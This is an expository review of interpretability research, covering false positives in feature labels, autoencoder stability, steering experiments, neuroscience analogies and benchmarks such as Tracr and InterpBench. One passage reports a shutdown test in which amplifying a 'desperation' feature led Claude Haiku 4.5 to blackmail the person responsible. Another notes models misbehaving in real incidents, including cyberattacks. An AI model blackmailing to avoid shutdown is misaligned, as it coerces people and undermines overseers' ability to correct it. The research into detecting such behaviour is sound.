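In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond. It tested many spots separately without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 spots each have a 5% chance of a false positive, about 500 will seem to respond.

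*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which researchers run a full analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. It lists examples from probes, sparse autoencoders and studies of circuits. Correcting for the number of tests removes the false signal in the salmon's brain scan, but it doesn't remove the harder cases in networks, where a result is far better than guessing but no better than a random network's.

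Their remedy is to repeat the analysis on many randomised networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 100 randomised networks does as well as the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven do, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. They applied this test to three sets of probes, using 100 randomised networks for each.

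| What the probe predicted | Compared with a simple guess | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive, from BERT | Every layer much better | No layer clearly better |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Better | Only the middle layers better |
| Where a named place is on the map, from a small Pythia model | Much better | Clearly better by the final layers |

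In the map result, the embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates. Random layers lowered this figure to about 38%, and the trained layers raised it slightly. The model seems to learn something about geography in its later layers, but a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited those layers with information that was already in the input.

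BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, despite the result for film reviews. A review that contains "terrible" is easy to classify from its words, and random layers preserve the words. A task that required interpreting phrases such as "not terrible at all" would be a better test of what training added.

Méloux and colleagues consider random networks only a first step, because several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well. In their smallest example, two units, A and B, both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Keeping only A or only B preserves the network's behaviour. The two explanations are equally simple, so a researcher can't choose between them on simplicity, but can test them by forcing each unit to 1 when the input is 0. Forcing A to 1 makes the output 1, which rules out the explanation with only B,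 and forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation with only A.

They exempt exploratory work from these requirements because its purpose is to generate hypotheses. By that standard, collecting the texts that most activate a feature and writing a label for it is a good way to begin. Reporting the label as a finding about the model before testing it is a mistake.

### Training the autoencoder again

Researchers also get different sets of features when they train the same autoencoder twice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same GPT-2 activations. The autoencoders differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers counted two features from different runs as the same if their directions were less than about 45 degrees apart. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning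 they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

The two groups had different kinds of label. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable features. Explanations for stable features more often described phrases, grammar or meaning. Given only the explanation, GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy. Stable features also had more effect on GPT-2's predictions. Removing them from the rebuilt activations made the predictions much worse, while removing four times as many unstable features made them only modestly worse.

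Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they occupied much the same subspace (a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions) in every run, so they were not just noise. Suppose a group of activations can lie anywhere in a plane. One autoencoder might describe the plane with features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with features at 60, 180 and 300. Either set can rebuild every point. For example, the second autoencoder rebuilds a point at 60 degrees with one feature, while the first adds its features at 0 and 120 in equal amounts. Yet each feature is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other set, so none of them match. A researcher could therefore give all six features different labels even though both sets describe the same plane.

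Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with known features. Eighty of the features each had their own direction, and the other 20 shared a plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The test shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all the unstable features in GPT-2. *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (2021) had already reported that groups of learned features are often stable and interpretable even when individual features are not.

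Defenders of autoencoders also have a good reply to the random-network results, based on reproducibility. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, even though the features' labels could still score highly. Measuring reproducibility therefore detects a difference between trained and random networks that label scores can miss.

However, the stability of the features depends on the autoencoder's type and size. An older type that penalises active features had almost no unstable features, but its rebuilt activations explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% in the main experiment. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a 15-feature autoencoder five times and matched 93% of its features between runs, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large autoencoders. A few broad categories are much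 easier to recover than thousands of narrow ones.

Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the choice of object, whether a unit, a feature or a group of features, as a hypothesis. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the parts that carried it out changed. In such cases a label for the algorithm would last longer than labels for the parts.

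### Descriptions by input and by output

A label based on the texts that activate a feature most describes only what activates it, not how it affects the model's output, which in Lehky and Sejnowski's terms depends on its projective field. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is mostly active in sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, the model wrote more about war. The two descriptions make sense together, since the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but someone with only one of them would have mislabelled the feature.

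They made output-side descriptions in two ways. In the first, they multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses at its last step to score every token, then listed the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. In the second, they raised the feature's activation while the model read 32 random passages, then listed the tokens whose scores changed most. A language model then wrote a description from either list.

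They also needed two tests. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote several passages, then did the same for two other features. A language model acting as judge had to pick which of the three sets fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

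Labels from top texts usually did better on the input test than labels from the two output methods. For single units in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 86% of the top-text labels passed, compared with 71% and 74% for the output methods. The top-text labels did worse on the output test. For one group of autoencoder features in Gemma 2, a small Google model, 49% passed, compared with 57% and 55% for the output methods. The top-text labels therefore contained some information about what features do, but not much. Combining the methods generally gave the best results on both tests.

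Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23 they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 the output description was a more general version of the input one. For the remaining 13, the two descriptions had no clear relation. Because every description had passed, bad labels can't explain all of these differences.

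Researchers call a feature "dead" if no text in their collection activates it, which was true of up to 29% of the features in some Gemma autoencoders. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-side descriptions to write new inputs for dead features. These inputs activated 62% of the features they tried in the model's residual stream, the running list of activations that each layer reads and adds to, but only 9% of those they tried in another part of the model. Most of the residual-stream features they tried had therefore seemed dead only because the collection lacked the right texts, much as Hubel and Wiesel's cells had seemed unresponsive when shown only spots. But most of the successful inputs were a single token with no context, so it is unclear how often these features matter in ordinary text.

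### Features that steer as predicted

The best evidence for a feature's label is a correct prediction about the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 presents two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote tokens related to green. A researcher with only these descriptions would give them the same label. When the model answered a question about the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed its answer from green to red, while suppressing the other changed nothing.

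The researchers then looked at which later features each one connects to. The first connects to features for the six-character codes that web designers use for colours, and the second connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". If the first feature helps produce these codes, suppressing it should affect the model's answer when someone asks for the code for green. When the researchers suppressed it, the answer changed from 00FF00, the code for green, to 0000FF, the code for blue. This is the kind of falsifiable test that Leavitt and Morcos had asked for.

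They next tried the approach on ten groups of features with similar descriptions, where only one feature in each group changed the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the one that changed the answer. On the scale below, 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
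|---|---|
| Top texts | 0.457 |
| Top texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top texts and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the top texts, Claude's rankings were little better than random. The researchers had chosen groups in which the ordinary descriptions looked alike, so those descriptions were bound to give poor rankings, and ten groups is a small sample. The rankings improved when Claude knew the later features, but they were far from perfect even when it had all the information.

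The same approach helped with a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Several of its features had labels related to desperation, and most of these connected to features for discussing desperation. One connected to features for acting on it, and amplifying that feature was the only change that led the model to blackmail. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like a colleague's preliminary findings at a lab meeting. The results are still good evidence that some features have roles that researchers can predict but that the usual label may not reveal.

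### What the laboratories study now

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole models part by part. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress by experiment. A method that produces attractive labels but doesn't help with the chosen problem would count as a failure.

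Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly tried to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now gives priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers need to inspect activations to catch problems. Another is that models have misbehaved in real incidents, including cyberattacks, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

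Features remain part of this work. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and introduces a new version. But the team also studies larger objects, such as concepts of emotion and a "global workspace", a set of internal thoughts that may never appear in the model's output. It reads these thoughts with the Jacobian lens, which is built by measuring how small changes in a layer's activations affect what comes later and averaging the results over many positions in text. Some positions make the average much noisier. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 describes an improved lens that sorts activations into clusters, fits each cluster separately and mostly discards those that give poor readings.

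Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its own activations into ordinary language. Each translation describes what the model is representing at one moment, so researchers don't have to give a part of the model one permanent name. But a fluent translation can be as convincing as unit 221's questions about songs. Researchers can test it in the same ways, by checking whether random activations produce equally plausible sentences and whether changing the activations alters the model's behaviour as the translation implies.

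## What full access and known networks make possible

The tests that expose weak labels in language models, such as retraining an autoencoder or changing an activation, rely on access that neuroscientists don't have. Chris Olah, who worked on the curve detectors, wrote in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that he was sometimes struck by how much easier his job was than a neuroscientist's.

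Olah lists six advantages. A researcher can record every unit's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and return later to units that haven't changed. Researchers can also read the network's weights, whereas even a complete map of a brain's connections may not include their strengths. Convolutional networks reuse the same weights across an image, so there are far fewer distinct units to study. Olah counts about 1,000 in the early layers of InceptionV1, compared with about 150 million neurons in human V1. Researchers can compute an input that strongly activates a unit, and they can silence units or edit single weights. Finally, they can all study the same network. Olah and his colleagues know unit 4c:447 of InceptionV1 as a car detector, and he could recognise units by eye in artwork that a colleague had posted on Twitter.

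Researchers can also record a network at many points during training and interfere with its development, as Lindsay (2022) notes in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. All this requires the weights, which companies keep private for many leading models.

The 6502 chip, simulated in software, offered nearly the same access.

| | Living brain | Simulated 6502 | Trained network |
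|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | A noisy sample of cells | Every transistor | Every unit |
| Connections | Complete maps only for very small brains | Complete | Complete, with every weight |
| Repeating an experiment | Cells tire, change and die | Exact | Exact |
| Removing parts | Limited and often imprecise | Any transistor | Any unit or weight |
| Copies | None | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Origin | Partial records of development | The designers' account | Any stage of training that someone saved |

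Jonas and Kording had complete data, but the standard analyses didn't lead them to the chip's adder. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) find the same gap between data and understanding in artificial networks. Researchers know every weight and can repeat any experiment perfectly, but they don't understand the system as a whole.

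Lindsay sees a benefit in recording everything, because researchers who can't explain the data then have to consider that their analysis is at fault. Neuroscientists with partial recordings often blame signals from an unrecorded brain area or a change in the animal's state instead.

### Difficulties that access doesn't remove

The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that machine learning runs into the same problems of explanation as neuroscience, including the number of experiments required. In the worst case, the number of groups of units that must be silenced to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the size of the network. Only 50 units can be grouped in 2⁵⁰ ways, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 36 years.

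Testing 50 units one at a time would take only 50 tests, but it would miss any function that two units can each perform alone. Even fast computers can't test every possible group of units. However, the worst case may not be typical, and researchers can use the weights to guess which groups are worth testing.

The essay also describes localisation illusions, in which an intervention wrongly ties a function to one part of a network. Researchers may change a behaviour by altering one group of units, then find that editing weights elsewhere produces the same change. Simplified descriptions of a network's activity can also mislead, because they may fit the training data well but fail on a different kind of input.

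Full access solves the problems of noise, missing cells and short recordings, but researchers still have to choose what to vary and work out what a part does from the effects of changing it.

### Are trained networks more like brains or chips?

If trained networks resemble processors, neuroscience's methods may fail on them much as they failed on the 6502. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's weights to a compiled program, which people can hardly read, and the network's architecture to the machine that runs it. In this analogy, interpretability means recovering a program from its compiled form.

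Lindsay emphasises that artificial networks resemble brains. Their units add up weighted inputs, work in parallel and get their connections through learning. Many neuroscientists already think of neurons in roughly this way, so their tools suit artificial networks better than they suit a processor. Some tools still don't carry over. For example, neuroscientists have methods for studying noise shared between neurons, but most artificial networks have no noise of their own to measure.

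Trained networks have also predicted how the brain is organised. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* describes a network that Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained to recognise 450 kinds of object and name 1,700 celebrities. Removing some units impaired its recognition of faces but not objects, and removing others did the reverse. The group then trained a network to categorise food, expecting no such separation because nobody had found a food area in the visual cortex. The network developed a separation anyway, and other teams have since found areas in the human brain that specialise in food. The effects of removing units would alone be weak evidence that networks resemble brains, since damaging some transistors in a microprocessor also stopped only one game. The food result is stronger evidence because the separation appeared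 in the network before anyone had found it in the brain.

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, offer a reason why single cells might be informative. They argue that non-negative firing rates and the brain's need to save energy push cells towards representing meaningful variables.

Suppose two units have to represent two independent variables, x and y, each equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The network could use one unit for each variable, or it could mix them, using (x + y)/√2 for one unit and (x − y)/√2 for the other. Both codes contain the same information. If activations can be negative, both codes also use the same energy, measured as the average sum of the squared activations.

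If activations can't be negative, each unit needs a constant added so that its lowest value is zero. The constant is 1 for an unmixed unit. For a mixed unit it is √2, because both variables can be at an extreme at once. The energy is then

one variable per unit: 2 × (1/3 + 1²) = 2.67

mixed units: 2 × (1/3 + (√2)²) = 4.67

where 1/3 is the average square of each unit's activation before adding the constant. The unmixed code is much cheaper, so a network that saves energy should use it, and an experimenter would find one unit tuned to x and one to y.

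The answer changes if x and y are never extreme together. If |x| + |y| never exceeds 1 and all the allowed pairs are equally likely, the penalty is 1.33 for the mixed code and 2.33 for the unmixed code. A tuning curve therefore depends on the statistics of the animal's environment as well as on the cell's function.

Recording from single units can also show which algorithm a network uses. Whittington and Dorrell take an example from Devon Jarvis and colleagues, in which a network sorts four points into two classes. The class depends on whether x and y match, but a third input, z, also differs between the classes. The network learns to read z with two hidden units if the difference in z is large, but uses four hidden units, one for each point, if it is small. Anyone who recorded from the hidden units could easily tell the two solutions apart. Whittington and Dorrell show that minimizing energy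 use can explain the switch. A network needs large weights to read a small difference, and large weights use more energy.

Ruling out negative activations doesn't guarantee that each unit has a single meaning. InceptionV1 rules them out, yet many of its units respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because of superposition. In a language model's residual stream, activations can be negative, so there is less reason to expect any single number to mean something. Sparse autoencoder features typically can't be negative, and only a few are active at once. But researchers impose these constraints after the model is trained, and the constraints may not match how it computes.

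Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". They say vision needs much more work because neuroscientists often don't know what task the brain is solving. The motor cortex is also difficult for them, because its tuning curves fit several accounts even though its firing rates can't be negative. If their argument is right, single-unit tuning is a better clue in some trained networks than it was in the chip, but researchers have to check whether the constraints hold in each network they study.

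### Testing the tools

Lindsay proposes that neuroscientists use artificial networks to test their methods. A researcher would apply a method to a network, derive a prediction from the result and test it on the same network. The method might produce nothing interpretable, a vague intuition, a clear prediction or, best of all, a correct prediction. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and report every result, because neuroscientists rarely hear about analyses that failed. She and the computer scientist David Bau also argued for such tests in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023).

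In one of Lindsay's examples, a network classifies handwritten digits despite several kinds of visual noise. A method called demixed principal component analysis might separate its activity into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to the noise. If that separation is right, removing the noise patterns should make the network better at recognising digits. If it doesn't, the method has given a neat but incorrect description of the network's activity.

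Lindsay prefers trained networks whose workings nobody knows, because researchers who already know the answer may steer a method towards it and may design methods that find only the simple mechanisms they expect. The chip study supports her concern, since Jonas and Kording already knew which signals to look for in their six components.

However, a successful prediction doesn't show what a method has missed. Suppose a circuit has ten parts and a method finds six. Silencing those six may damage the network exactly as predicted, and the researcher may never learn about the other four. Only someone who already knows the whole circuit can count the missing parts, so researchers need to test methods on known networks as well as test their predictions.

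### A network compiled from a program

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built networks whose workings they knew from the start. Their compiler, Tracr, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network used for language models. They compare ordinary interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at anything familiar.

Their main example calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The program has two steps:

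1. Mark each letter with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't.
2. At each position, average the marks up to and including that position.

At position i, the output is therefore

output(i) = (mark(1) + mark(2) + … + mark(i)) / i

The compiled network stores 14 numbers for each letter. Twelve describe the input, including which letter it is and its position. An MLP, a layer that processes each position separately, writes the mark into the thirteenth. An attention head then averages the marks and writes the answer into the fourteenth. The network also has two layers that do nothing, because the standard design alternates between attention and MLP layers.

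Here is how it handles the letters x, a, c, x. The last row shows what would happen if an experimenter changed the third mark to 1 just after the MLP wrote it.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | x | a | c | x |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Output with the third mark changed | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

A probe could detect the letter "x" perfectly before any layer had run, because the letter is part of the input, and equally well after every layer. But by the time the attention head runs, the network has two copies of this information, the original letter and the mark. Changing the stored letter at that point would not affect the output, while changing the mark would alter it exactly as expected from the program. These interventions identify the copy the network uses, which the probe can't do.

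Recovering a program from the weights of a network compiled from it can work well. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to do this. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it wrote did the same job as the original. But the model learned from many examples made by the same compiler, and nobody has the source code needed to make such examples for trained language models.

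Compiled networks are also unusually tidy, with most weights set to zero and each variable stored separately. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a compression step that forced the variables to share space. The "x" network still worked with 6 numbers per letter instead of 14, and it had dropped information the task didn't require, such as whether a letter was an "a".

After compression, a network that sorts numbers had almost perfect accuracy, but the outputs of its layers no longer matched the original's. Their average similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The original had a separate slot for each position that a number could move to, while the compressed network seemed to represent the position as a single quantity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would say that the program was still behaviourally faithful to the network, because it gave the right outputs, but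 no longer explanatorily faithful, because it didn't give the right intermediate steps. The researchers' description of the network had become partly wrong even though they had closely controlled the compression.

### Which methods found the circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used interchange interventions to train new networks to follow known programs, as a compromise between tidy compiled networks and trained ones that nobody understands. In the "x" example, an interchange intervention means running the network on x, a, c, x but replacing the marks with those from another text, such as a, x, x, a. The output should then be the fractions for the second text. Training pushes the new network to respond to such swaps as the compiled one does.

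In an earlier version of this training, the parts assigned to the program could behave correctly while other parts also influenced the answer. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by swapping the activations of the other parts too, and penalising any change in the output. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained network.

InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main ones to compare methods for finding circuits, the parts and connections that carry out a task. They scored each method by how well it separated the true connections from the others.

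| Method | How it judges a connection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Replaces its signal and measures the change in output | Joint best |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates the change from slopes at several points | Not reliably different from ACDC |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | Trains a mask that switches connections off | Close third |
| Subnetwork probing on parts | Trains a mask that switches whole parts off | Clearly worse than ACDC |
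| Edge attribution patching | Estimates the change from one slope | Poor |

A randomly chosen ACDC score has about a 74% chance of being higher than a randomly chosen score from subnetwork probing on parts. An earlier comparison, based on a few circuits that people had mostly worked out by hand, found the two methods about equally good. On one network, though, every other method except plain edge attribution patching beat ACDC.

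Estimating an input's effect from a single slope can give the wrong answer. Suppose a part's output equals its input up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 3, the slope is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope between 0 and 3, which gives 1/3, and multiplies that by the change in input, 3, to get the correct effect, 1.

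Gupta and colleagues found that slopes in their networks were very small, possibly because they kept training until the networks passed every test. The way they built the benchmark may therefore partly explain why plain edge attribution patching did badly. They call InterpBench a worst-case analysis, and argue that a method that fails on such simple networks won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. This conclusion is too strong if the failure comes from a peculiarity of the simple networks. Lindner and colleagues point out that some methods might depend on properties that real models have and compiled models lack.

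The known answers are also in some doubt. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, parts outside the supposed circuits affected the output. They accept that the circuits may not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable.

### From built networks to trained ones

Finding a circuit doesn't explain what its parts do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 of the InterpBench networks to test whether AI agents could explain the parts. An agent received the circuit and example inputs and outputs. For each part, it made observations, proposed a hypothesis, wrote code to test it by intervention, and tried again if the hypothesis failed. It then assigned each part one of five roles, described what the part did, and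 identified the task the whole circuit performed.

Khan and colleagues also tried three of the models on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary trained language model. Description quality in the table runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Correct roles | Description quality | Correct tasks | Parts of the Llama circuit explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 of 10 |
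| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | Not tested |

The scores for roles are less impressive than they look. Of the 163 parts, 120 are MLPs and 43 are attention heads. The numbers of parts in each role suggest that 72 of the MLPs are "mappers" and 32 of the attention heads are "aggregators". If so, an agent that labeled every MLP a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would score 64% without doing any experiments.

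An agent can also name the task without understanding the circuit. On a subset of 31 networks, Khan and colleagues compared their procedure with Claude Code, a general coding agent that used the same model but was free to choose its own method. Both named the task correctly 77% of the time. Yet Claude Code intervened in the network in only 15 cases, and in four it worked from the examples without loading the network. A benchmark for explanations needs to include questions that an agent can't answer from inputs and outputs alone.

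Gemini scored highest on the built networks and did by far the worst on Llama. Khan and colleagues found that it often treated signals that merely correlated with the answer as if they caused it. The built networks gave it little practice at avoiding this mistake, because every part the agents had to explain belonged to the true circuit, and an agent could do well by assuming that every part mattered. That assumption would lead to poor results on Llama, whose circuit included parts that seemed to point towards the answer but had little effect when the researchers intervened on them.

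One circuit with ten parts is too little evidence to show how often such reversals happen, and newer models may do better. But the result is good reason not to assume that success on built networks carries over to trained ones. Future benchmarks could include parts with no role, backup parts that take over when others fail, and networks that perform many tasks at once.

Researchers can also test methods on trained models. According to Khan and colleagues, *MIB*, a 2025 benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, scores circuits by how faithfully they reproduce the full model's behaviour. This avoids the artificiality of built networks, but there is no known answer to check against, so a circuit can score well and still be wrong about the intermediate steps.

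Replacing part of a trained network with a hand-written version, as researchers did with the curve units, is a stricter test. Lindner and colleagues cite work by Neel Nanda and others on a small transformer that had learned modular addition, the kind used on a clock face. Replacing some of its parts with an idealised version of the algorithm sometimes made the network more accurate, which is strong evidence for the explanation.

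### Rules drawn from neuroscience's record

Other researchers have looked to neuroscience for rules about drawing conclusions. In 2024 Martina Vilas and colleagues proposed a framework for interpretability based on lessons from cognitive neuroscience. One such lesson comes from the history of testing visual cells with spots and bars. Anyone who applied it to BERT's unit 221 would have tried a second collection of texts before naming the unit.

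Hu and colleagues consider that framework high-level and think researchers still lack a general logic for inferring mechanisms from results. They offer six principles, and the table pairs each with work it might have changed.

| Principle | Study | Extra step |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers find depends on how they measure it | Ablation in image networks | Check whether units rank the same when set to zero and to their average |
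| The choice of what to study, such as units or groups, is a hypothesis | The ten curve units | Compare removing the units with removing the whole group of directions |
| A system may contain information that it doesn't use | Place units in image networks | Erase information about position and see whether the network still names objects |
| Knowing that a part matters doesn't reveal its role | The Donkey Kong transistors | Predict which sums a damaged transistor would spoil |
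| Knowing the roles doesn't reveal how the parts work together | Silencing LIP in monkeys | Also silence an area that might compensate |
| Researchers should look for what stays the same when details change, then reconsider what they chose to study | Labels for autoencoder features | Retrain the autoencoder before labelling |

Hu and colleagues support the principle about unused information with evidence from human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. For the principle about measurement, Hu and colleagues note that the results of swapping activations can depend on how researchers alter the input and which score they use.

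Some of the principles would have been more useful than others. The instruction to retrain an autoencoder is specific, and anyone with enough computing power can follow it. Doing so would have prevented many labels for features that never reappear. The principle about roles is harder to apply. Someone following it would be less likely to publish "Donkey Kong transistor" as an explanation, but wouldn't know to look for an adder.

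Strict rules could also suppress discoveries. Hubel and Wiesel found orientation tuning by accident, with a stimulus that no preregistered plan would have included. They couldn't say whether the cat used the cell's signal or how the cell worked with others. A journal that demanded evidence for every principle would have rejected one of the most productive findings in neuroscience.

Hu and colleagues avoid some of this danger by allowing a study to address only some of the principles, in any order, and by saying the principles should not become a static checklist. Lindsay's demand for plans made in advance applies to tests of methods rather than to the search for new phenomena, which also makes it easier to defend. The rules are most useful when a researcher moves from reporting a pattern to claiming what the pattern does.

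Access to the whole network makes it much easier to follow exploration with controlled tests than it is in neuroscience. An experimenter recording from a cell in a cat's brain may lose it within hours, so each control takes time away from exploring. Someone who finds an odd unit in a saved network can explore it freely, then test the best idea on fresh copies and new inputs. The tests still take computing time and, more importantly, someone has to think of the rival explanations they should rule out.
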